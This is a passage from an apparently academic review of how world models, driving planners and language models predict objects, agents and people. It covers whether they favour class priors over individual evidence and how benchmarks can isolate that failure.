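The errors in the table don't establish the claim in the title of Xiao and colleagues' paper, *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*. These errors measure only the distance from the true future, so a model could have a large error because it followed the common rule or because it was wrong in some other way.

The direct evidence is a set of example trajectories in which MaNGO, the best competing method in two dimensions, predicted paths after the collision that were closer to the common-rule future than to the true one. A preference for the common rule would produce this pattern, but a few examples can't show how often it happens. The share of all test predictions that were closer to the common-rule future, reported separately for each training ratio, would be stronger evidence.

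The case is weaker for Cosmos and Wan, which Xiao and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. TailWorld's common rule is common only in its training data, which these two models never trained on, so there is no particular reason to expect them to favour that rule. They may, however, have learned other expectations about collisions from their own training videos. Their errors could also come from the unfamiliar graphics, difficulty using one video as a demonstration for another, or mistakes in measuring positions in the generated footage.

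### Ignoring the evidence or never learning the physics

A model that has never learned how bounciness affects a collision can't use evidence that a ball is bouncy. Its forecasts may look like those of a model that has learned the effect but doesn't use the evidence. The first model needs to learn the physics, and the second needs to give more weight to its observations.

In QuantiPhy, Li and colleagues led the models through each calculation in four steps, starting with measurements in pixels. Most models did worse, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 27.7. The researchers think many models couldn't do the intermediate steps reliably. If so, some models may have relied on typical sizes because their own measurements were poor, and giving those measurements more weight would not have helped.

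PhysMind's results on another benchmark, CLEVRER, show that a model needs a way to apply physics as well as good evidence. Some questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects in a scene. The language model answered 16% of these correctly when it had only the reconstructed paths of the objects, and 72% when it could also rerun the scene without that object. For questions about what would happen next in the original scene, the paths alone were just as good, at 61% against 60%.

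Researchers can also look for physical information inside a model. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators. They ran the generation process backwards from existing videos to recover the internal states that would have produced them. They then trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to tell from those states whether a video was physically possible. Probes on the best model's states averaged 81% accuracy, while probes on the compressed video that the generators work with did no better than chance.

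Esmati and colleagues also used the falling-ball videos of Kang and colleagues. A linear probe recovered the ball's initial velocity almost perfectly from two video generators, and with an R² of 0.88 from a third (1 would be perfect). A video generator can therefore represent how fast an individual ball is moving, which makes it more plausible that some generators have the relevant information but fail to use it. But Kang and colleagues had trained different generators, and the probes used states from the complete video, which made their task easier than continuing a video from three frames.

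A probe can also read a quantity that doesn't influence the output. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to different layers of the generators, physical plausibility suffered most in layers other than those where the probes worked best. They describe their results as correlational.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of models that turn video into internal representations. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, and direction from about a third of the way through. Probes that distinguished possible events from impossible ones worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the output. A system that uses only the final layer might therefore miss information computed earlier. However, neither this study nor Esmati and colleagues' study tested whether a probe could read a latent parameter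 such as mass or bounciness.

TailWorld could help separate the two explanations. If a model predicts rare collisions accurately when rare and common rules are equally frequent in training, it has learned the physics and can use the calibration video. Researchers could then train the same network with the common rule 16 times as frequent and the variety of the other rules unchanged. If its predictions for the same tests shifted towards the outcome the common rule would produce, that would be strong evidence that it favoured what is usual over what it had seen.

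## What goes wrong when the class is a kind of agent?

A ball bounces the same way whether or not anyone has predicted its path, but a driver, a customer or an opponent in a game chooses actions by a policy that can depend on everything that has happened so far, including what the predictor did. A model can therefore correctly identify someone as a human driver and still be wrong about that driver's policy.

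### Choosing from a list of types

A common way to predict an unfamiliar agent is to list a few policies it might be following and find out which fits best. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call this the type-based method. Each type is a program that takes the history of the interaction and gives a probability for each action the agent could take next. An expert can write the types by hand, or software can extract them from past data.

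The method keeps a belief, which is a probability for each type, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × the product of the probabilities that the type gave to the observed actions

The agent then calculates the expected payoff of each action it could take, weighting each type's predicted response by the probability it assigns to that type, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the predictions eventually become correct if the other agent never changes type and its type is on the list with a starting probability above zero.

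The proof doesn't cover an agent whose policy is missing from the list. Suppose a robotaxi often has to merge in front of the same delivery driver. Its list contains a courteous type, who lets it in 90% of the time, and an assertive type, who does so 30% of the time. It initially assigns each type a probability of 50%. The real driver is neither type, and always lets the robotaxi in when it noses forward but never when it waits. In the first 20 encounters, the robotaxi noses forward ten times and waits ten times, so the driver yields ten times.

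The odds of the courteous type triple (0.9/0.3 = 3) each time the driver yields and fall by a factor of 7 (0.7/0.1 = 7) with each refusal. After ten of each, the odds are (3/7)¹⁰, or about 1 to 4,800, so the belief in the assertive type is 99.98%. Yet the assertive type predicts a 30% chance of yielding every time, while the true chance is either 0 or 100%, depending on what the robotaxi does.

The belief becomes this strong because Bayes' rule only compares the types with each other. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so evidence against the courteous type counts in favour of the assertive one, even if the assertive type also fits badly. The driver's real policy would have given these 20 responses a probability about 6 million times higher than the assertive type did, but it wasn't one of the candidate types. Detecting this mismatch takes a separate statistical test of whether the favoured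 type fits the observed actions.

The robotaxi's next actions can make the error permanent. If it always waits for a driver it believes is assertive, the driver never yields again, so the robotaxi no longer sees the behaviour that would contradict its belief. Each refusal to yield multiplies the odds of the assertive type by another 7.

This meets the three-part criterion if the class is "human driver". The label is right, and repeating it wouldn't help, but knowing how this driver responds to a car nosing forward would. If the classes are the two types, however, neither is correct, and the case resembles Uber's label "other".

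Albrecht and colleagues give a simpler example of a permanent error. One player alternates between left and right, and the other has to match it once to complete a task. If the second player considers only one type, which alternates in the opposite order, it will choose the wrong side every time. But considering only incorrect types can also be harmless. With two other incorrect types, each right in only about half of the rounds, the second player succeeds by the second round because both types correctly predict the first player's move in that round.

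They suggest adding a type that learns from the other player's actions, which would eventually discover the true order. The robotaxi would also have to edge forward occasionally, because if it always waits, it can't observe what the driver does when it doesn't wait.

### How agents differ from objects

Agents can change policy. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player who switches at random between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once the player has taken both actions, each type has given one of them a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Adding the probabilities of the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, avoids this. But if a player always plays A, the new method settles on a probability of two-thirds for the correct type and one-third for a type that chooses between A and B at random, however many actions are observed.

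Agents also respond to how others treat them, and that treatment depends on a prediction, so an early misprediction can change an agent's later behavior in a way it can't change a ball's. Albrecht and colleagues tested their method on 78 simple two-player games, giving it ten candidate types that always included the other player's true type. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, but its starting beliefs could still affect its payoffs much later, because different beliefs led to different opening moves and the other player adapted to those moves.

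Finally, agents can conceal their type. Consider two types that both cooperate for as long as their partner does. If the partner stops cooperating, one type has a 10% chance of turning permanently hostile and the other has a 50% chance. A thousand rounds of cooperation provide no evidence about which type the partner faces. If the agent turns hostile, that event favours the second type by 5 to 1, but its later behaviour provides no further evidence because both types are then equally hostile.

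Neither type in this example is trying to hide anything, but a swindler who deals honestly until a large enough sum is at stake produces the same kind of record on purpose. This problem is specific to agents, since an object such as a ball can't choose which evidence to give about its mass.

### Partners who behave like the training partners

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit list of types, but it can still depend on an assumption about other agents, because it has only learned what works with the ones it trained with. In self-play, these are copies of itself.

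Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this assumption in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained with that model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. A planning algorithm that took human behaviour into account also had an advantage, but only when it had the exact model of its partner, so knowing that the partner was roughly human wasn't enough.

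Training with varied partners helps only if they differ in the relevant ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that all aimed for the highest score. When a human partner wanted to cook only tomato soup, the agent still added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had coordinated in different ways, but none had a preference that lowered the score.

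*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on deliberately different conventions (ways for two players to coordinate) and tested four agents with 25 people. The agent trained this way was the only one to score above 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak because the study was small and the p-value was 0.045.

### Self-play drivers in unfamiliar traffic

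Self-play now runs at a much larger scale. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained planners for up to 100 billion simulated steps, then tested them in eight kinds of traffic. The other vehicles followed the self-play policy in one kind and the Intelligent Driver Model in another. In a third they imitated human driving, and in a fourth they replayed recorded trajectories without reacting to the planner. The other four kinds were aggressive, normal, cautious and a mixture of those three styles.

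The planners drove through 1,000 scenarios selected from Waymo's data for having a lot of interaction. A planner scores zero in a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane, up to a maximum of 100. These are the average scores in four kinds of traffic, and across all seven kinds other than self-play:

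| Planner | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model | Cautious | Replayed | Average of the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 43.0 |
| Imitation of human driving | 33.8 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 24.4 |
| Rule-based (PDM) | 29.2 | 24.1 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 20.6 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 10.8 |
| Hybrid of PDM and self-play | 74.0 | 57.1 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 50.9 |

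The scores alone are weak evidence for Distelzweig and colleagues' conclusion that self-play planners overfit to the traffic they trained with. The self-play planner's score fell by 28% in unfamiliar traffic, but those of the three planners that had never trained with self-play traffic fell by 28%, 36% and 48%. Self-play traffic seems to be easier for all the planners. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, the self-play planner's score fell from 64.6 to 55.6, and PDM's fell further, from 67.1 to 55.7.

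The collision rates are better evidence. The self-play planner caused almost no collisions among cars that drove as it did. Among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, it caused about ten times as many, and this rate did not steadily improve with more training. The gap was even larger when the reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. If the planner had only needed more practice at driving, more training should have helped in both kinds of traffic.

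One plausible explanation is that cars in self-play learn to make room for each other. A car following the Intelligent Driver Model reacts mainly to the car ahead, so it may not slow down for one that pushes in from the side. To measure how much of the gap comes from the training partners, researchers could train another planner only among Intelligent Driver Model cars and test both planners in both kinds of traffic. As with PlanT 2.0, they would also need the planners' forecasts to tell whether a wrong prediction caused a collision.

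The hybrid planner follows PDM's rules and uses the self-play policy only when all 15 of PDM's proposed plans would score zero. It then checks the policy's top-ranked actions against constant-velocity forecasts of nearby road users. The hybrid scored highest in seven of the eight kinds of traffic in the interactive scenarios and in all eight in the random ones, but it still lost 31% of its score in unfamiliar traffic.

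Self-play can also include more varied partners. A system called GigaFlow gives each simulated driver different rewards, so training exposes the policy to many driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues call this highly effective, but training took ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

### Language models that predict people

A language model's training data describes far more people than any driving policy has encountered, but what people write about human behaviour may differ from how they behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. Suppose one option is a certain $5 and the other is a 60% chance of $10. The second option has a higher expected value, $6, but many people would take the $5.

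The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The predictions were informative, with a correlation of 0.61 with those choices, but they greatly overstated how consistently people chose the option of higher expected value.

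The format of the data accounts for a little of this gap. GPT-4o gave one answer per problem, while the human data are the share of people who chose each option. If the majority always preferred the higher expected value, and those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the human correlation would be only 0.87. The rest of the gap, from 0.87 down to 0.48, has to come from people's preferences. Liu and colleagues also asked models to predict the shares directly and found similar results.

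In another test, GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. The gambles were the same, so the difference came from the label. This suggests that GPT-4o associated the class "human" with a policy that real humans don't follow.

People make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues showed models 47 choices between sets of sweets and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to what one would infer if the chooser were rational. A model can therefore seem realistic to human judges because it shares their assumptions, even when it predicts behaviour poorly.

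Later results are more mixed, although most come from tests of the choices models make, as themselves or while playing a person, rather than their explicit predictions of people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning pushed models towards maximising expected value, with little of the extra weight that people give to losses. Models prompted to feel mild fear never gambled, although fear only makes people more cautious. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational ones in tasks about beliefs.

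Excessive rationality also doesn't explain every error. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated experiments from operations management and found that models usually reproduced the direction of human biases but not their size. In one experiment, people forecast demand from past sales. The rational strategy was to adjust each forecast by 0% of the previous forecast's error in a stable market and 94% in an unstable one. People adjusted by 59% and 89%. All the models adjusted less than people did, which brought them closer to the rational strategy in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one.

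A model can match people's average behaviour while following a different policy. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) gave models tasks in which they learned about options by trying them. The models' overall choice rates resembled people's, but their choices depended much more on the most recent outcomes. Such a model could accurately predict how often people choose an option and still be wrong about what a person does after a loss.

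### Individuals within a social group

Language models often receive a person's social group as a label. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of 3,200 people in the United States with those of four models prompted to answer as members of 16 groups. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers to a question with five possible ratings, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the ratings.

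An answer could also focus too much on the label. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see images of crowds at the border. Across all four models, answers for this group were often closer to what other people imagined its members would say than to what the members said themselves.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the lack of variety, that training rewards the most likely text, is incomplete. If 60% of a group gives one answer and 40% gives another, the usual training loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%, not when it always gives the more common answer. Later training to make models helpful and inoffensive may explain more, and the researchers suggest it as the likely reason the two GPT models were especially uniform. But a model that had gone through less of this training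 also gave answers that were too similar. Making the sampling more random didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before it reached human levels of variety on most measures.

More information about the individual might be expected to help. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person. They compared these "digital twins" with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 studies:

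| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale. Giving the model the individual's earlier answers barely improved accuracy, but it helped the model rank people. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with the earlier answers.

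Peng and colleagues argue that the twins rely too much on the underlying model and on demographic stereotypes. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins were closer to the demographic versions (an average distance of 0.132) than to the real people (0.252).

Both patterns would also occur with good predictions. As in the braking example, the best estimate for an individual lies between their record and the class average. If predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, squared error is lowest when they vary only a fifth as much as the truth does. If two people guess a stranger's height from age and sex, their guesses will usually be closer to each other than to the right answer. Low variation is a fault in a simulated population, but it doesn't show that a prediction for one person gave too little weight to that person's answers.

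A better test would be to train an ordinary statistical model on the same 500 answers. If that model predicted the new answers much more accurately than the twins did, the twins must have failed to use evidence in the earlier answers. If it did no better, the earlier answers may contain little information about the new questions.

Other studies of digital twins have reported better results. Peng and colleagues cite one in which twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers later. They note that such tests use well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. In their own studies, the twins strongly preferred default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one. None of the newer models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall than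 GPT-4.1.

*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also found large errors in the average. On two questions about trust in health care, the twins expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people did. Like the people, the twins showed no significant differences between demographic groups, but twins that all give similar answers would show none anyway.

### Simulated customers

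Developers also use language models to play customers when they test other AI systems. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order, and a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people, who role-played the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

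The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. These models tended to provide all the details at once and stay polite when something went wrong. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

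In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with people. They chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates in simulation, from 0 to 100%. On the tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

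Part of the result for the hardest tasks could be chance. Each level was based on five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five about 17% of the time. A set of tasks chosen because the agent failed every run will therefore include some that are easier than the five failures suggest.

The differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because every group did tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design, so the simulation almost exactly matched its success with the first group and overestimated its success with the second by more than 10 percentage points. Among people aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were smaller and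 not statistically significant, with success rates of 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya.

Describing real customers more accurately in the prompt may not be enough to make a model act like them. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini to reflect what they had learned about people. Some features of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and success rates with it moved further from those with people. They tested this on only 50 tasks, and a different prompt might work better.

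*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes comparing simulators with real users both as a group and individually. One measure compares the overall pattern of simulated conversations with that of real ones. Another replays particular conversations and checks whether the simulator keeps each user's goals, constraints and persona. A simulator could do well on the first measure by producing the right proportions of patient and impatient customers, even if it made the wrong customers impatient.

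## How can a benchmark isolate this failure?

A bad forecast can come from a wrong label, a noisy measurement, a chance event or the model's reliance on class, and a single error score doesn't distinguish between these causes. A benchmark can separate them by changing the model's inputs and measuring how much each change improves the forecast.

### Three scores

The three-part criterion translates directly into a test. Researchers run the model three times on the same cases: with the label it assigned, with the true label, and with the true label plus the individual's true dynamics. Suppose the cases are 100 trucks, and the dynamics are how hard each truck brakes. The average errors might be:

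| What the model receives | Average error (m) | Reduction (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own label | 3.0 | |
| The true label | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| The true label and true dynamics | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Wrong or uncertain labels account for 0.1 metres of the error, and missing information about the individual trucks accounts for 2.1. The remaining 0.8 metres come from sources such as measurement errors, drivers' unpredictable choices and flaws in the model. If the scores had been 3.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the total error would be the same, but most of it would come from classification failure.

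Averages can mix the two failures. The 0.1 metres could come from five mislabelled trucks, each with 2 metres of extra error. Researchers should calculate the differences for each truck, and count an error as "right category, wrong dynamics" only if the model labelled that truck correctly.

The 2.1 metres also may not be the model's fault, because even a perfect model needs evidence of how a truck brakes. A fourth run could supply the true label and a record of each truck braking. Suppose the error then falls to 2.5 metres. To find out how much the record could have helped, the researchers could use a simple statistical program to estimate each truck's braking from it, then give the model that estimate in place of the true value. If this reduces the error to 1.1 metres, the model's poor use of the record accounts for 1.4 of the 2.5 metres.

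### Models without the right inputs

Many world models have no label input. If the model accepts text, the prompt can name the object. Otherwise, researchers can test only objects that the model identifies correctly, which they can check with a probe of its internal states. This keeps wrong labels from affecting the result, provided the model uses the information that the probe reads, but it doesn't measure how much wrong labels harm predictions.

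For a model with no input for mass or friction, researchers can train a second version that has one. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for a task in which a robot pushes a block with a hidden centre of mass. The overlap between the predicted and true shapes was 51.5% without information about the physics and 60.9% with the true values. A version that inferred the physics from a video clip reached 65.1%. In another task, the version with true values became much less accurate outside the range it had trained on. The score with true values is therefore a useful reference, but it isn't always the best a model could reach.

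A model may also be unable to use the true values of the hidden properties. *IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) tested this with T-shaped blocks that look identical but differ in bounciness, friction and how easily they rotate. Its model predicts V-JEPA 2's representation of the scene one second after a push. In the first design, giving the model the true values reduced the error by only 6.9%. This doesn't show that the hidden properties hardly matter, because even the block's true future position reduced the error by only 16.8%, so the model was bad at using any information about motion. After Jin and Chou added a component that converts positions into V-JEPA 2's representation, the same true values reduced the error by 22.9%.

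If giving a model the true dynamics helps only a little, either the dynamics are unimportant or the model can't use them. Supplying the true future shows which explanation is right, but it can't show that an error meets the criterion.

Another method needs no extra input. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) vary a hidden property in a simulator and measure how strongly the forecasts and the true outcomes depend on it. Suppose each extra unit of drag shortens an object's true glide by 20 centimetres but shortens the forecast glide by only 5. The ratio of the forecast slope to the true slope is then 0.25. It would be 1 if the forecasts depended on drag as strongly as the true motion does, and 0 if they didn't depend on it at all.

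### Choosing the test cases

The scores are only informative if the cases exclude other explanations:

| Design rule | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Keep appearance the same and vary the dynamics | Misclassification and unfamiliar appearance |
| Show enough evidence to identify the dynamics | Errors that no model could have avoided |
| Choose cases in which the possible futures differ | Correct forecasts by models that ignore the evidence |
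| Swap in another individual's evidence | Gains from recognising the scene or just having more input |
| Include ordinary individuals | Models that expect everything to be unusual |
| Report each subgroup separately | Opposite errors that cancel out in the average |

Physion++ and TailWorld follow the first rule by placing objects that look the same under different physics. Fail2Drive's closest test does the reverse by replacing an emergency vehicle with an ordinary car that makes the same manoeuvre. This test can show whether a model relies on a vehicle's class, but not whether it can tell two ordinary cars apart by how they move.

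To check whether their world models received enough evidence to infer each hidden property, Tan and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate it from the same observations. The network recovered drag almost exactly from clips of an object gliding freely, but its R² was only 0.41 on clips dominated by contact with a robot finger. A world model that can't work out the drag from those contact clips may lack the evidence rather than be ignoring it.

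More evidence isn't necessarily more informative. In *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model has to predict moves on a grid where a hidden rule changes what each command does. It was right 31.8% of the time with no examples and 69.1% with 256 different ones. With 256 copies of a single example, it reached only 36.8%.

The possible rules also have to lead to different results. In *Relational Learning as World Modeling*, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) simulated databases like those a company might use to track orders. They built 200 pairs of databases with identical contents but different hidden rules, and performed the same action on both databases in each pair. The results differed in 65% of 12,800 tests. In the other 35%, a model that had inferred the other database's rule would still have given the right answer.

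The length of the forecast matters for the same reason. In Jin and Chou's experiment, evidence from three earlier pushes made almost no difference to forecasts 0.2 seconds ahead, when many blocks had not yet been touched. It reduced the error by 8.8% at 0.5 seconds and 11.6% at one second. A benchmark that scored only the shortest forecasts would have shown little benefit from the evidence.

### Swapping the evidence

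Extra input can improve a forecast for the wrong reason, for example by helping a model recognise the scene. Yan and colleagues tested this by changing where the examples came from. Examples from a different layout with the same rule worked just as well as examples from the same layout, giving 69.1% accuracy. Examples from the same layout with a different rule reduced accuracy to 22.0%, below the 31.8% the model scored with no examples. The model was therefore following the rule in the examples even when it was the wrong one, since ignoring them would have left its accuracy near 31.8%.

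Zhang and Kasneci kept the examples from the right database but shuffled which action went with which result. Their model's score fell from 0.664 to 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether a model remembers a room it has visited before or infers it from recent clues, *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) replaces all but the last five steps of the model's history with steps from another world.

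A swap can also measure how much weight a model gives to observations of an individual. In the earlier braking example, the class average was 3 m/s² and four observations of one car averaged 6. If we replace those observations with four that average 3, the model with the correct spread lowers its estimate from 5.4 to 3.0, which is 80% of the change in the evidence. The model with the narrow prior lowers its estimate only from 3.4 to 3.0, or about 14%. These percentages are the weights w from the formula. We can measure them without looking inside the model, but they don't show which weight is right.

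### When varied dynamics test nothing

Many benchmarks give each simulated episode different physics and test whether a model does better when it can infer the physics from earlier observations. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues show in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) that such a benchmark may leave the model almost nothing to infer.

Their measure, predictive headroom, is how much the best possible forecast of the next step would improve if it could use the hidden parameter θ as well as the current state s and action a:

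headroom = average of [log p(s′ | s, a, θ) − log p(s′ | s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state. The second probability averages over the values of θ that are still plausible given where the agent is now. If headroom is close to zero, a model that doesn't use past observations can predict the next step nearly as well as one that is given the hidden physics.

In one test, an agent moves at random around a small grid while a hidden wind pushes it. When every open position and every wind are weighted equally, knowing the wind is worth 0.871. Weighting the positions by how often the agent visits them lowers this value to 0.620, partly because the agent is often against a wall that stops the wind from moving it. Also accounting for what the agent's position reveals about the wind lowers the value to 0.077.

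A simpler wind shows why. It blows left or right with equal probability and always pushes the agent one cell. In an open cell, knowing the direction is worth log 2, or about 0.69. But the agent drifts with the wind, so it is usually on the left when the wind blows left. If 95% of visits to a particular cell occur with a left wind, knowing the direction there is worth only about 0.20, and a model with no memory can forecast well from the agent's position alone.

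Smirnov and colleagues increased the headroom from 0.078 to 0.723 by moving the agent to a random position every two steps. In a second test, a hidden force pulls an object towards one of four corners. Resetting only the object's position every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, because its velocity still revealed the force. Resetting the velocity as well raised the headroom to 0.473.

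Headroom can also be low because the hidden parameter has little effect. In a third test, each action had a hidden probability of failing, and headroom was between 0.055 and 0.062 however the researchers weighted positions and parameters. Resetting the agent would not help in this case. The benchmark would need larger differences in failure probability or different actions.

In 160 of the 384 Physion++ trials that Yang and colleagues used, no curtain separates the motion that reveals the hidden property from the motion the model has to continue. A model might do well on these trials by extending the current motion, without inferring friction or bounciness.

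However, headroom covers only the next step, and small differences can build up over a longer forecast. If two cars start braking at the same point from 15 metres per second, one at 3.4 m/s² and the other at 3.0 m/s², their positions differ by only 2 millimetres after a tenth of a second, but by more than 4 metres once both have stopped. A benchmark for road users should therefore measure headroom over the full length of the forecast.

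### What accuracy hides in InfiniteWorld

*InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) tests whether vision-language models notice unusual physics. Its benchmark has 15,229 questions about 3,382 simulated videos. Some videos have normal physics. The others change one or two of six factors: the direction of gravity, its strength, friction, bounciness, air resistance, and a force that pushes moving objects sideways.

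Each question has five versions with the same wording and the same correct answer. The first has no video, the second shows 12 frames in order, and the third shows the same frames shuffled. The last two repeat the ordered and shuffled versions with frames that a video generator has redrawn in a different style. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score with ordered frames, 55.9%, compared with 36.7% from the text alone. Shuffling the frames reduced its score to 43.8%, which suggests that it was using motion as well as the look of individual frames. Redrawing the ordered frames reduced its score to 47.8%.

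Overall accuracy gives a misleading picture of how the models treat unusual physics. One task asks which factor is unusual, with "none" as one of four options. The results below are for ordered frames. Accuracy on normal videos follows from the published totals:

| Model | Correct overall | Correct on altered videos | Correct on normal videos | Altered videos called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
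| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.9% | 21.3% | 90.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 59.1% | 37.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2% | 52.9% | 14.1% | 4.7% |
| Always answering "none" | 35.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3.8-27B and Luna score less than seven percentage points apart overall, but they make opposite errors. Qwen usually calls unusual physics normal, while Luna nearly always reports something unusual, even when the physics is normal. A benchmark with only altered videos would have made Luna look far better than Qwen.

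Zhang and colleagues conclude that models persistently prefer familiar physics. Qwen's results fit that conclusion, but the preference may depend more on how readily a model answers "none" than on how well it sees. Qwen and Sol were each 27 percentage points more likely to call a normal video normal than to call an altered one normal, so by this simple measure they distinguished normal from altered physics equally well. Luna's difference was only about 9 points.

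Without any frames, Luna answered "none" to only 2.8% of the questions about altered videos, so its errors aren't simply an overreaction to the videos either. The question asks which aspect of physics is different, and this wording may have biased Luna toward naming one. Qwen answered "none" to 94.8% of the same questions without frames. The text-only version therefore shows how each model tends to answer before it has any evidence.

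In another task, the model sees two videos with the same unusual physics and must judge whether a third video matches them. Sol was right 75.6% of the time overall and 86.2% when the third video did match. When the third video changed the same factor by a different amount, Sol was right only 31.8% of the time. These cases matter most for forecasting, because a model that identifies a surface as slippery but not how slippery it is will still mispredict where an object stops.

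InfiniteWorld doesn't follow all of the design rules. One task asks about an object's height at two particular times, but the frames have no timestamps and never include both times. Always answering "about the same height" scores 47.1%, slightly more than Sol's 46.5% with ordered frames, although Zhang and colleagues chose that answer after looking at the answer key. A scene's layout can also depend on its physics. For example, scenes with altered bounciness include staircases, so a still frame may hint at the answer. The benchmark also tests whether models can recognise and describe unusual physics, which is different from forecasting under it.

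### Changing the cause and checking the effect

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts by changing what causes the motion. They adapted six video generators to predict how a hanging object, usually a lamp, swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Each generator receives the first frame and the ceiling's motion, and produces 12 seconds of video.

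In 24 new cases, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions. They then compared the change in the generated motion with the change in the true motion:

score = (typical error in the predicted change) / (typical size of the true change)

A generator counted as following an intervention if its score was below 0.5 and the two changes were positively correlated. Wan followed the intervention in 60 of the 63 versions, SANA in 27, and the other four generators in 53 to 63 each. A generator that ignored the intervention would have scored above 0.74 every time. Because the motion before the intervention was the same, a generator could not pass by continuing the original swing.

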